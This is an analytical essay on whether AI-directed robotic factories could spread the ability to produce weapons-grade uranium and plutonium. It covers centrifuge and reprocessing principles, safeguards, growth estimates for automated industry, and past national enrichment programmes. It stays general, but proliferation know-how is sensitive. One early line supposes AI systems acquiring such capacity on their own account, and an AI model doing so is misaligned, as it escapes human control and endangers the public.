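# Would General-Purpose Robotic Industry Put Nuclear-Capable Manufacturing Within Wide Reach?

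## Why is making fissile material the hard part of a nuclear weapon, and what might robots change?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to countries and groups that lack them. It has been slow. More than eighty years after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. Much of the reason is political, since many countries that could have tried to build the weapons did not want to. The other obstacle is practical, because a weapon's core needs material that does not occur naturally in usable form, and producing it has taken large plants, precise machines, special metals, skilled people and years of work.

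General-purpose robotic industry, meaning factories in which AI-directed machines do nearly all the work and can switch between products, might weaken that obstacle. Some forecasters expect such factories to also build more robots and factories, so that capacity compounds. If they could make almost anything, they could build a plant to produce nuclear material, and a capability that has so far belonged to governments might spread to firms, small states or AI systems acting on their own account.

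### Two materials, two kinds of plant

For weapons, fissile material means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Very few governments control most of it. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, reports that Russia and the United States held roughly 94 per cent of the highly enriched uranium a year earlier. Anyone else who wants a stock must produce it, unless they steal it or are given it.

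Both materials start as uranium ore. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can keep a chain reaction going, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon builders usually want more than 90 per cent. Regulators class uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, though that threshold is more a legal and inspection convention than a physical boundary.

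Enrichment is hard because uranium's two main isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A plant has to sort them by weight, and their weights differ by little more than one per cent. The usual tool is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium in gas form. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe a hollow tube, called the rotor, turning at very high speed. The spin presses the heavier atoms slightly harder against the wall, so one outgoing stream of gas carries a little more uranium-235 than went in and the other a little less. The rotor is the most demanding part of the machine. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment step by step and in parallel to raise the quantity.

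Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors, where neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. It must then be separated from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) rates reprocessing as easier in principle than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated by ordinary chemistry. But used fuel is intensely radioactive, so the work requires heavy shielding and remotely operated equipment. Robots that excel at machining metal would therefore help mainly with centrifuges, while robots that tolerate radiation would matter most for plutonium.

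### Factories before physics

Specialists strongly agree that producing fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Wood and colleagues call it the most difficult step. The Union of Concerned Scientists treats a shortage of this material as the main constraint, and Hickey (2021), in *Breaking down the jargon*, calls enrichment and reprocessing the biggest obstacle for anyone seeking the bomb.

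Most of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons, went to the sites that produced fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down about $1.89 billion of spending through the end of 1945, in the dollars of the day. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, cost $390 million. Together they accounted for 84 per cent of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, cost $74 million, or 4 per cent.

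The Oak Ridge figure includes a headquarters, utilities and a research laboratory, and without them the share for production plants falls to about 74 per cent. The Americans were also in a hurry and ran several enrichment methods at once. None of these was the centrifuge, which their engineers had tried and failed to make reliable. A later country with one proven method would have different costs. Still, making the material cost about twenty times as much as designing the device, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

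In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues from the same accounts that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of science. Nearly three quarters of the money went on building plants and buying equipment, as opposed to running them. By Wellerstein's account, German physicists during the war were not hopelessly behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to turning that understanding into an industry. The public remembers the bomb as mainly a work of science, Wellerstein explains, because the physics was the easiest part to declassify, while official histories left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants.

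This means that weapon design, though not trivial, was never a single secret that governments could lock away. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper within the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), points out that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood this before the first test. Governments could watch the material instead. Panda calls nature "somewhat kind to humanity" because only two isotopes, of two elements, can serve as the core.

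### What inspectors and export officials rely on

Nuclear controls depend on the production of fissile material being slow, large and specialised. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors try to notice a diversion early enough for governments to step in, rather than physically stopping it themselves. Wood and colleagues call this deterrence through timely detection, and it works only if making the material takes time and leaves detectable signs. Export controls restrict the supplies needed for production. Most are item-based, meaning that an exporter needs a licence to send a listed item across a border. The lists include dual-use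 items, which are equipment, materials or software with both civilian and weapons-related uses. A suspicious order serves as a warning even when the licensing office refuses it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that governments find the final assembly of a weapon hard to observe, so they have long focused on fissile material production, both to limit proliferation and to detect it.

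The arrangement has gaps, and governments have mostly closed them in response to alarming discoveries. As Hickey stresses, the NPT does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a state may lawfully build much of what it would need. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and its discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it. Montgomery records in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that governments tightened export controls after Iraq, and again after they uncovered the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge parts and plans.

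Allison and Herzog worry that this habit of catching up after a crisis will no longer be enough. Commercial demand steadily advances AI and manufacturing technology, whether or not anyone is thinking about weapons, while detection improves in bursts. They build a simple model of the race in which detectors start with a score of 50 and proliferators with 20. They chose these scores, rather than measuring them, to reflect the current view among specialists that detection is ahead, and they present the model as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast. The model cannot show that manufacturing technology will remove the production barrier, so that claim needs a separate argument.

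### The claim, premise by premise

Put as strongly as it can be, the argument that robots would spread the capacity to make fissile material runs like this:

1. AI-directed robots can do general precision manufacturing, including difficult work on products they have not made before.
2. Manufacturing of that kind covers what a fissile material plant needs.
3. Access to it spreads widely.
4. No other constraint stops a user who has it.

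If all four hold, many actors who cannot produce fissile material today will be able to.

Premise 1 would be false if robots could mass-produce familiar goods very well but still needed people to set up, measure and correct any work that was new and exacting. The number of robots in a country would not show whether this was the case, because a million of them could be welding car bodies without any being able to replace a good toolmaker.

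Premise 2 can fail even if robots match the best toolmakers, because a plant needs more than machined parts. Someone has to obtain uranium and convert it into a gas. The rotors need unusually strong, light materials, and reprocessing needs machines that survive radiation. A finished plant must also be commissioned, which means testing and adjusting it until it runs as intended. Commissioning may depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing. If even one of these requirements is beyond what a general factory can do or buy, premise 2 is false as stated. A weaker version might survive, in which robots make most of the plant and the user must find the rest.

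The difference between software and factories is decisive for premise 3. Allison and Herzog base much of their concern on how common general-purpose commercial AI already is, which is reasonable for AI models, since a copy costs almost nothing. A robotic factory, however, is a building full of expensive equipment with an owner. The premise fails if a handful of companies or governments own the capable factories and decline certain orders, or if regulators can see what the factories make. It also fails if access turns out to be of little use to those who gain it. Montgomery distinguishes a technology's arrival in a country from its adoption, when users get it into regular production, and from its integration into a larger programme, and shows that earlier nuclear technologies often stalled after arriving. It is uncertain how far that record applies to robotic factories, because much of the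 stalling came from scarce tacit knowledge and weak local industry, which AI-directed factories would supposedly remedy.

Premise 4 is the most vulnerable of the four, since a single binding constraint defeats it. That constraint could be electricity, uranium supply, or the months a plant needs before it yields anything, during which another government may find it and act. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp observes that most countries able to build nuclear weapons have not done so, and attributes this to their economic and security ties and to international norms. Such unwillingness does not count against the premise, because it affects how many new nuclear states to expect rather than which countries could become one.

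The wording also obscures a difference between the premises. Premises 1 and 2 are plausible only for the most capable factories imaginable, while premise 3 is plausible for robotic factories in general, most of which may assemble furniture or pack food. The argument works only if the factories that spread are the ones that can do the exacting work.

### Parts, plants and weapons

People use "nuclear-capable" for three quite different achievements: making centrifuge components, running a plant that produces fissile material, and having a weapon. They often cite evidence about one in arguments about another.

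Libya bought blueprints and many of the components from the Khan network but never got a working plant out of them. It gave up the programme under British and American pressure, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Montgomery quotes Khan's later remark that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, the trained people and the know-how. Iran eventually succeeded, but slowly. Wood and colleagues date its first foreign blueprints and components to 1987 and its first tests of a complete cascade to April 2006. Technical difficulty accounts for only part of those nineteen years, because secrecy and a suspension that Iran agreed with its negotiating partners also caused delay. Still, the Iranian case shows that having the parts is weak evidence of when a plant will run. A demonstration that a robot can make a good rotor would be similarly weak evidence.

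Japan has no nuclear weapons, though it owns 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium by the count of Friess and colleagues, more than the United States has available for weapons. All of that plutonium is under safeguards, and about four fifths of it is stored in France and Britain. Friess and colleagues add that every state with a civil nuclear industry has some capability to produce weapon-usable material. To get a weapon, such a state would still have to decide to build one, remove the material from inspection, and then design and make a device that works. Robots might shorten the design and manufacturing, but they have no obvious bearing on the decision to build a weapon.

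The conclusion of the four-premise argument is about the middle achievement, a running plant. This is the right focus, because most of the cost and monitoring have been in the plant.

### Two places to start from

The LessWrong essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that nuclear weapons would stay costly even if expertise became free, because of "the irreducible physical costs of enrichment and large-scale industrial manufacturing". By contrast, Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the technical barrier had fallen long before AI, and that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

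The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kemp is writing about states, which have budgets, territory and engineers. In the MIT News interview, Kemp still acknowledges one real difficulty, that a government must know how to run a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. The essay compares nuclear weapons with biological ones, which it suggests even non-state groups could afford. A centrifuge plant can be feasible for a middling government and still be far beyond a cult or a company.

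The two views lead to different expectations of robots. If Kemp is right, robotic factories would add little for a competent state and would matter mainly to governments too disorganised to run a programme and to actors smaller than a state. The essay's position looks more reassuring, but it depends heavily on the cost of large-scale manufacturing being "irreducible". That cost would remain even if expertise were free, but robots that build factories would lower it, by an amount that depends on how fast such an industry could grow and how many of its own inputs it could make.

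## How fast could a robot-run industry expand, and what would it be able to make?

Industry has always grown slowly because machines need human workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots that could do all of a factory's work would remove that limit. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean the rapid growth in physical output that might follow once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Their research group, Forethought, published the paper as a rough note and warned that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

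Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start with people still doing the physical work while AI watches through phone cameras, directs them, and replans whole factories. They guess that individual workers might produce twice as much, that better organisation might triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again. Together these would give a one-time gain of roughly tenfold. That estimate is probably generous, because the best firms outproduce average ones partly by owning better equipment, which AI advice would not provide.

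Fully autonomous robot factories come next, and from then on growth can compound. The paper describes a network of factories whose machines make parts for other machines. The network can reproduce itself only as a whole, unlike a humanoid robot that builds a copy of itself. The paper predicts that nanotechnology will follow, with microscopic machines that build almost any structure. The argument about nuclear manufacturing does not depend on such speculative technology, because robot factories would be enough.

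### Two estimates of the doubling time

The doubling time is how long the stock of robots and factories takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its initial value in two ways, both assuming today's hardware and plentiful AI that can control a robot as well as a person controls their body.

One estimate compares what American factories own with what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs. If everything the factories produced were new factory equipment, they would match their existing stock in about two years (5.4 / 2.6 = 2.08). (The note mistakenly prints billions instead of trillions. Opportimes (2026), quoting Commerce Department data, gives value added of $2.65 trillion for 2022, and the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by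 industry* (2025) gives about $2 trillion for 2013.)

That division assumes the new equipment sits idle until the two years are up. If it starts work at once, and its output also goes into new equipment, the stock grows continuously at 1/2.08, or 48 per cent a year, and doubles in ln 2 × 2.08 = 1.44 years. Davidson and Hadshar make other adjustments instead. Robots can work day and night, which they think outweighs the human labour missing from the figures. Very capable AI managers might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

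The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too short. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over about ten years. An industry that doubles every year has to pay for a whole new set of factories every year, which makes the factory part of the price about ten times as large. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar judge that both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years. They say a robot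 earns six times as much in two years as in five months, when the correct figure is 4.8, but the factory is only part of a robot's cost, so their conclusion still holds. They then halve that doubling time because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is included in the current price, and again reach about a year.

They are right to put less weight on this method, because the $40,000 wage comes from an economy short of workers and would fall as robots became common. A more basic problem is that robots are a small part of what an industrial economy has to reproduce. Most of it is buildings, machinery, power stations and materials. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but estimates that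 the economy as a whole would take about a year to double.

The main text of the Forethought note gives the initial doubling time as "on the order of a year", but the final estimate in its appendix is a few years. Ten years of growth would multiply output by about 1,000 (2^10) if output doubled every year, but by only 32 (2^5) if it doubled every two years.

### Delay, wear and consumption

Davidson and Hadshar treat the time needed to build new factories as a minor correction because builders in a hurry can finish in under a year. But in a fast-growing economy, even a short delay slows growth substantially. If construction takes L years, the factories that open today were built from the output of L years ago, when industry was smaller. The growth rate g must then satisfy g = (1/2.08) × e^(−gL). A one-year delay raises the doubling time from 1.4 years to 2.0, and a two-year delay raises it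 to 2.5. Both delays are realistic. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries.

Machines also wear out, and not everything a factory makes is a capital good. The table starts with the estimate from American factories and adds these factors one after another. The rate of wear and the share of output reinvested are illustrative.

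| Assumption added | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All output becomes working capital at once | 1.4 years | about 120 times |
| Factories take a year to build | 2.0 years | about 30 times |
| A tenth of the capital wears out each year | 2.6 years | about 15 times |
| Only half of output goes into new capital | 6 years | about 3 times |

By Forethought's count, the world's stock of robots also took six years to double most recently. So the accounts of today's factories do not by themselves imply explosive growth. That depends largely on two further assumptions: that owners reinvest nearly everything, and that AI gets far more output from each machine. With full reinvestment, a one-year construction time and the same wear, doubling the output per machine cuts the doubling time from 2.6 years to 1.4, and quadrupling it cuts the time to 0.9. An estimate of "about a year"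 is therefore defensible, but it depends on a guess about the management skills of AI that does not exist yet.

Binder uses better data, from input-output tables, a tool that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds. Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if robots did all the labour, using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann developed for growing economies. Most output today is not capital goods, so the calculation shifts production towards whatever growth requires. In the results, output doubles in roughly a year, or in well under two years once construction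 delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

These speeds are for an economy that is already automated. The transition to that economy is slower, since today's economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again.

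Nothing like this has happened to a whole economy, though single products have come close. Denain and Rivière find that growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25 times a year to 2.8 times a year during the Second World War. But one product can grow by taking steel and workers from others, which an entire economy cannot do. Robin Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, gives doubling times for three eras of human growth: a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years now. A fall from fifteen years to one would be smaller than either of the earlier falls. Three eras are too few to establish a pattern, but they weaken the objection that growth rates never change much.

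### Would growth speed up?

The discussion so far has assumed that technology stays fixed. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, as most manufactured goods have, which would make the number of robots grow faster. They estimate from studies of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Taken literally, that leads somewhere strange. Suppose the rate doubles after every three doublings, as it would if robots followed the average for the whole economy. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the next three nine months, and the total never passes six years however many doublings follow. Something has to stop it. Forethought takes its ceiling from biology: rats in good conditions can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days.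 Davidson later discussed the case for weekly doublings with a colleague, William MacAskill, in Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

Animals show that physical systems can copy themselves that fast, but they are weak evidence that engineers could make an industrial economy do so. The cost studies are also limited evidence about speed, because production can get cheaper without getting faster. Concrete, for example, would still need time to set. The Forethought note acknowledges that one kind of equipment with a poor record of improvement could hold back all the rest. These doubts matter little for nuclear manufacturing, because a few doublings at the initial speed would already matter a good deal.

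### Energy, mines and chips

A growing industry must also build its own power supply. A solar panel's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it, which is very roughly a year for modern panels in sunny places. Multiplying the growth rate by the payback time gives the share of all energy that must go into building more panels. At one-year doubling, the growth rate is 69 per cent a year, so with a one-year payback, 69 per cent of the energy goes into new panels, leaving under a third for everything else. At two-year doubling, the share is 35 per cent. Binder uses a different argument but similarly thinks that an economy that gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one.

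Sunlight sets a more distant limit. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, which would be about 500 times what humanity uses now. If energy use rose in step with output, the world economy could double about nine times before it hit that limit. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, so it would hit the limit about a year before the decade ended.

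Raw materials look less restrictive. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. Binder expects a real shortage only of oil. This argument is convincing about cost, but less so about how quickly mining could expand. A new mine can take more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Permits and exploration account for many of those years, but mining's small share of output is no evidence of how fast the remaining work could be done.

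Denain and Rivière compared the world's production of each robot part with what a humanoid needs. Bearings, cameras and batteries are plentiful, and the world makes tens of billions of bearings a year. The scarce parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. If all the reducers now produced went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. They think reducer output could rise ten- to thirtyfold under extreme demand, because making them doesn't require clean rooms or the precision of chipmaking.

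Chips are harder because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and those machines depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. Binder finds that chips and robots together would be a small fraction of an automated economy's output, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would not affect growth much. But production can still stop if nobody can supply a part, even one that costs little.

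### Closure

Engineers who study self-copying factories use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts and materials that such a factory can make without outside supply. The idea of a self-copying machine goes back to lectures von Neumann gave in the late 1940s. His machine sits among a stock of simple parts and follows coded instructions to assemble a second machine, then copies the instructions and gives the copy to the new machine. Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction is logically possible, but his design assumed a supply of ready-made parts, and making those parts is most of the difficulty for real industry.

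A NASA summer study took up that difficulty in 1980 and published its results two years later as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team sketched a lunar factory that would start from a seed of about 100 tonnes, dig up Moon soil, run on sunlight and copy itself in about a year. They asked whether it could make every kind of part it needed, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. They thought 90 to 96 per cent closure was within reach, meaning the factory could meet that share of its own needs. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamins", their name for light but hard-to-make items such as electronics, precision instruments and ball bearings.

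At 96 per cent closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imports. The tenth doubling adds 512 factories, which need about 2,000 tonnes. Imports have to double each time the factories do, so in the long run the system grows no faster than its outside suppliers. The list of difficult items changes over time and depends on where the factory is. The NASA team listed ball bearings, which Denain and Rivière now count among the most plentiful parts, but the team's factory was on the Moon, where bearings could not be bought.

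Binder answers a similar worry about labour. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This argument holds when most people can learn the remaining task. It is much weaker if that task is building chipmaking machines or setting up an unfamiliar precision process, because a dismissed warehouse worker cannot take over that work.

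Closure also depends on who owns the system. Binder's 402 industries make up the whole American economy. A company or small country with a few thousand robots would own only a fragment of such an economy, with far lower closure, and would still have to buy chips, alloys and machine tools from others. The world economy could therefore grow explosively while almost every owner still depended on trade.

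### Factory robots in late 2026

About 5 million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 annual summary by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7 per cent a year, annual installations would double in ten years.

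Nearly all of these are arms that repeat a movement someone has programmed. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so every new job meant costly programming. This is why the most automated plants make the same thing over and over. "Lights-out" factories, which run with nobody on the floor, have existed for decades. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to build robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a stretch without supervision. People still design the process, adapt it for new products and repair the machines.

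Humanoid robots are supposed to be more adaptable. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites figures from the market researcher IDC showing that makers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. IDC estimates that only about 30 per cent went into real work, and the rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) reports a lower total of 19,100, with over 70 per cent for industrial and commercial use. The two sources may define use differently, since a robot in a company's showroom could count as commercial. Their figures imply that about 7,500 or about 13,000 of the humanoids shipped in those six months went to work, and both numbers are small compared with the number of conventional robots that factories installed.

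Humanoid robots still do narrow jobs in factories. Sellers recounts that robots from Figure AI spent 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Agility Robotics' Digit moved about 25,000 storage boxes at sites of the manufacturer Schaeffler with roughly 98 per cent accuracy. In Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), a BMW logistics executive admits that the humanoids are still slower than people, and Ben Armstrong of MIT suggests that simpler machines could do many of these jobs for far less money. Soft materials are also still difficult for robots to handle. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots in Chinese garment factories for which separating two pieces of cloth is still a demanding test.

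Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in the last quarter of 2026, and Elon Musk expects to need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current supply of reducers is enough for only half that many. They consider worldwide production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if robots become useful enough to set off a rush of demand at the end of 2027. They assume that people run the factories throughout. The consultancy Gartner is more sceptical and predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in full production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

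### When full automation might arrive

Robot shipments are a poor basis for a forecast if what robots lack is intelligence. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run machinery, so capable robots would soon follow. On this view, when capable robots arrive depends mainly on AI research, which has progressed much faster than robotics.

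Forecasters disagree by more than a decade. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, but still allowed about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Binder treats anything from 2030 to 2050 as possible.

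The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. AI could outperform experts from inside a data centre, but full automation also needs machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly, because software can be copied instantly and robots have to be manufactured. If the AI Futures Project is right and Binder's several years of build-out follow, the physical economy would first double in the early 2030s. On Erdil's median, the build-out could still be under way in the early 2040s, though some of it would presumably come before full automation. Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. But the forecasts that failed were mostly about software and revenue, so their errors are weaker evidence about construction.

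### Plenty of goods, few unusual parts

A thousandfold rise in output would not by itself mean that robots could make a centrifuge rotor. The growth estimates measure output in dollars, nearly all of it from ordinary things such as steel, motors, buildings and cables. Davidson and Hadshar rely on falling costs that come from making the same product in ever larger numbers. A part that no commercial factory makes has no such production history, so whoever wants it must work out the process, the measurements and the causes of failure from scratch.

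Precision work requires much lower error rates than warehouse work. If a machine has 100 parts and each has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden fault, only about 13 per cent of the finished machines will have none. Cheap robot labour helps by making it more affordable for a factory to scrap most of what it makes. But the factory still has to tell the good parts from the bad, and for an unfamiliar product that may be as difficult as making them.

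A strong counterargument is that an industry able to make nearly everything it needs could probably make nuclear equipment too. To copy itself, it would have to make its own reducers, bearings, machine tools and measuring instruments, so it would already have mastered a wide range of precision manufacturing, using AI that routinely solves new production problems. But an industry can grow enormously while still buying the hardest 5 per cent of what it needs from a few specialised suppliers, as nearly every industrial country does today. Whether robots could make nuclear equipment therefore depends more on what their factories still have to buy than on how many factories they build.

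## How long did countries take to build their own centrifuges?

To judge how much time robots could save, we need to know how long people took without them. Published answers range from about a year to never. Some of this variation is real, because some governments ran their programmes far better than others, but much of it arises because writers choose different start and end points.

### Kemp's twenty countries

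The best-known argument that countries built centrifuges quickly is Kemp's 2014 paper, which draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Kemp wanted to know whether technology controls had stopped anyone, or could have. Kemp told MIT News that the study was based partly on interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. It also uses an analysis of what a manufacturer needs to make a centrifuge, and once-secret American and British government studies.

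After the Second World War, a Soviet team that included captured German and Austrian scientists, among them Gernot Zippe, developed this basic centrifuge. It was much simpler than the Manhattan Project's type and ran reliably. American intelligence learned of it after the Soviets released Zippe. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, hired him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia.

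According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, the AEC then paid a contractor, Union Carbide, to develop the machine further, largely to learn how easily other countries might do the same. By Kemp's account, a team of at most 15 people learned within 15 months to make every component in-house, and designed, built and ran a working cascade. Although it had the Soviet design to work from, the support of a large industrial company and no need to hide, the team was very small for a technology that the Manhattan Project had given up on.

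Other programmes began on a similar scale. Australia's started in the 1960s with two people and had three to six researchers during its first three years. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that, from the 1960s on, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Montgomery cites Kemp's figure that countries took an average of two years to develop simple centrifuges they designed themselves.

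Accounts of the paper differ on how many countries did this alone. The paper counts twenty countries that succeeded, while the MIT News interview gives 21 programmes, though the number of programmes need not match the number of countries. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that thirteen of the twenty, about two thirds, built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives fourteen, but it counts countries that acquired centrifuges with very few people and little technical capacity, so the two groups need not be the same.

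Kemp argues that the barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s because the technology a weapon-seeker needs has stood still since the 1960s while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere. He wants governments to rely less on restricting equipment and do more to address the reasons countries want the bomb, by reducing the threat to those that are afraid and making the pursuit of nuclear weapons shameful for those that want prestige. Kemp would keep export controls, which still hinder better centrifuges and other routes to fissile material. Jenkins notes that Kemp also concedes that controls make a state develop the technology by itself and spend time finding its own faults. This matters here because an AI-run factory might be good at that kind of troubleshooting.

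### What American officials expected

In February 1960, Union Carbide's analysts sorted countries into three groups and estimated how long each would need to produce weapon material with centrifuges. They made new estimates in 1964, this time separating countries that knew something of American progress from those that did not.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with it |
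|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The company's own team ran a cascade after 15 months of work, yet its analysts raised the forecast for an industrial country working alone from five years to eight, probably because making weapon material in a plant takes much more than running a cascade in a laboratory. In 1960 the analysts had found no sign that anyone had successfully connected even two centrifuges, and they treated the cascade as a major problem separate from building the machine. The 15 months that Kemp's supporters cite and the eight years that a cautious official would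 have cited therefore come from the same company, within a few years of each other.

Algie Wells of the AEC thought in 1960 that 20 to 30 countries besides the United States and West Germany had the skills to develop centrifuges. Kemp's total of 20, half a century later, suggests this was a good guess.

### Nine programmes compared

In the table, "useful production" means producing enriched uranium in quantity, for fuel or weapons. A question mark means that the date is inferred or that published accounts conflict.

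| Programme | Start | First working machine | First cascade | Useful production | Foreign help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Union Carbide) | 1960? | 1961? | About 1962 | None, and none intended | Soviet design, through Zippe |
| Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany | 1950s to 1960 | About 1960? | Late 1960s? | 1970s | Shared work, much of it building on Zippe's |
| Pakistan | 1974–76 | 1978? | 1979–81? | 1982–85? | Stolen European designs, imported parts |
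| India | 1970s? | Not public | About 1985? | Early 1990s? | Disputed |
| Brazil | 1979 | 1982? | 1984? | 2000s | German machines bought in the 1950s, later help disputed |
| Iran | 1985–87 | 1990s | 2006 | 2007 | Designs, parts and machines from the Khan network |
| Iraq | 1987 | 1988–90?, for tests only | Never | Never | Old American design, then German engineers and firms |
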